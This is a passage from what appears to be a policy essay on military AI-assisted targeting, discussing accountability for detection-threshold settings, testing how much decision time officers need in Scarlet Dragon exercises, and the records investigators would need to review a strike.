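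The person responsible for the threshold should be accountable for misses as well as false alarms. Analysts mostly notice false alarms, so a person who hears only from them will tend to raise the threshold. According to Small Wars Journal, the June memorandum keeps commanders at every level personally accountable for their obligations. But a commander can hardly answer for footage hidden by an engineer's setting unless someone has told him what the setting is and what it can cause analysts to miss.

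The Army could use its Scarlet Dragon exercises to measure how much time officers need for each decision. It could mix proposals it knows to be wrong with correct ones, and give some officers 45 seconds for each, others two minutes and others ten. If officers with more time reject many more of the wrong proposals, 45 seconds is too short. If the extra time doesn't help, just as having hours didn't help the drone crew in Uruzgan, the problem probably lies in the evidence on the screen or in what the officers expect to see.

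To review a strike later, investigators would need a record of the software version, its threshold, the detections that scored too low to appear, and the time between each flag and the decision. If a strike killed a child, they could then find out whether the software had missed the child, scored the child just below the threshold, or put a box on the screen that everyone ignored. The first would call for new training pictures, the second for a lower threshold, and the third for a change in how people work.
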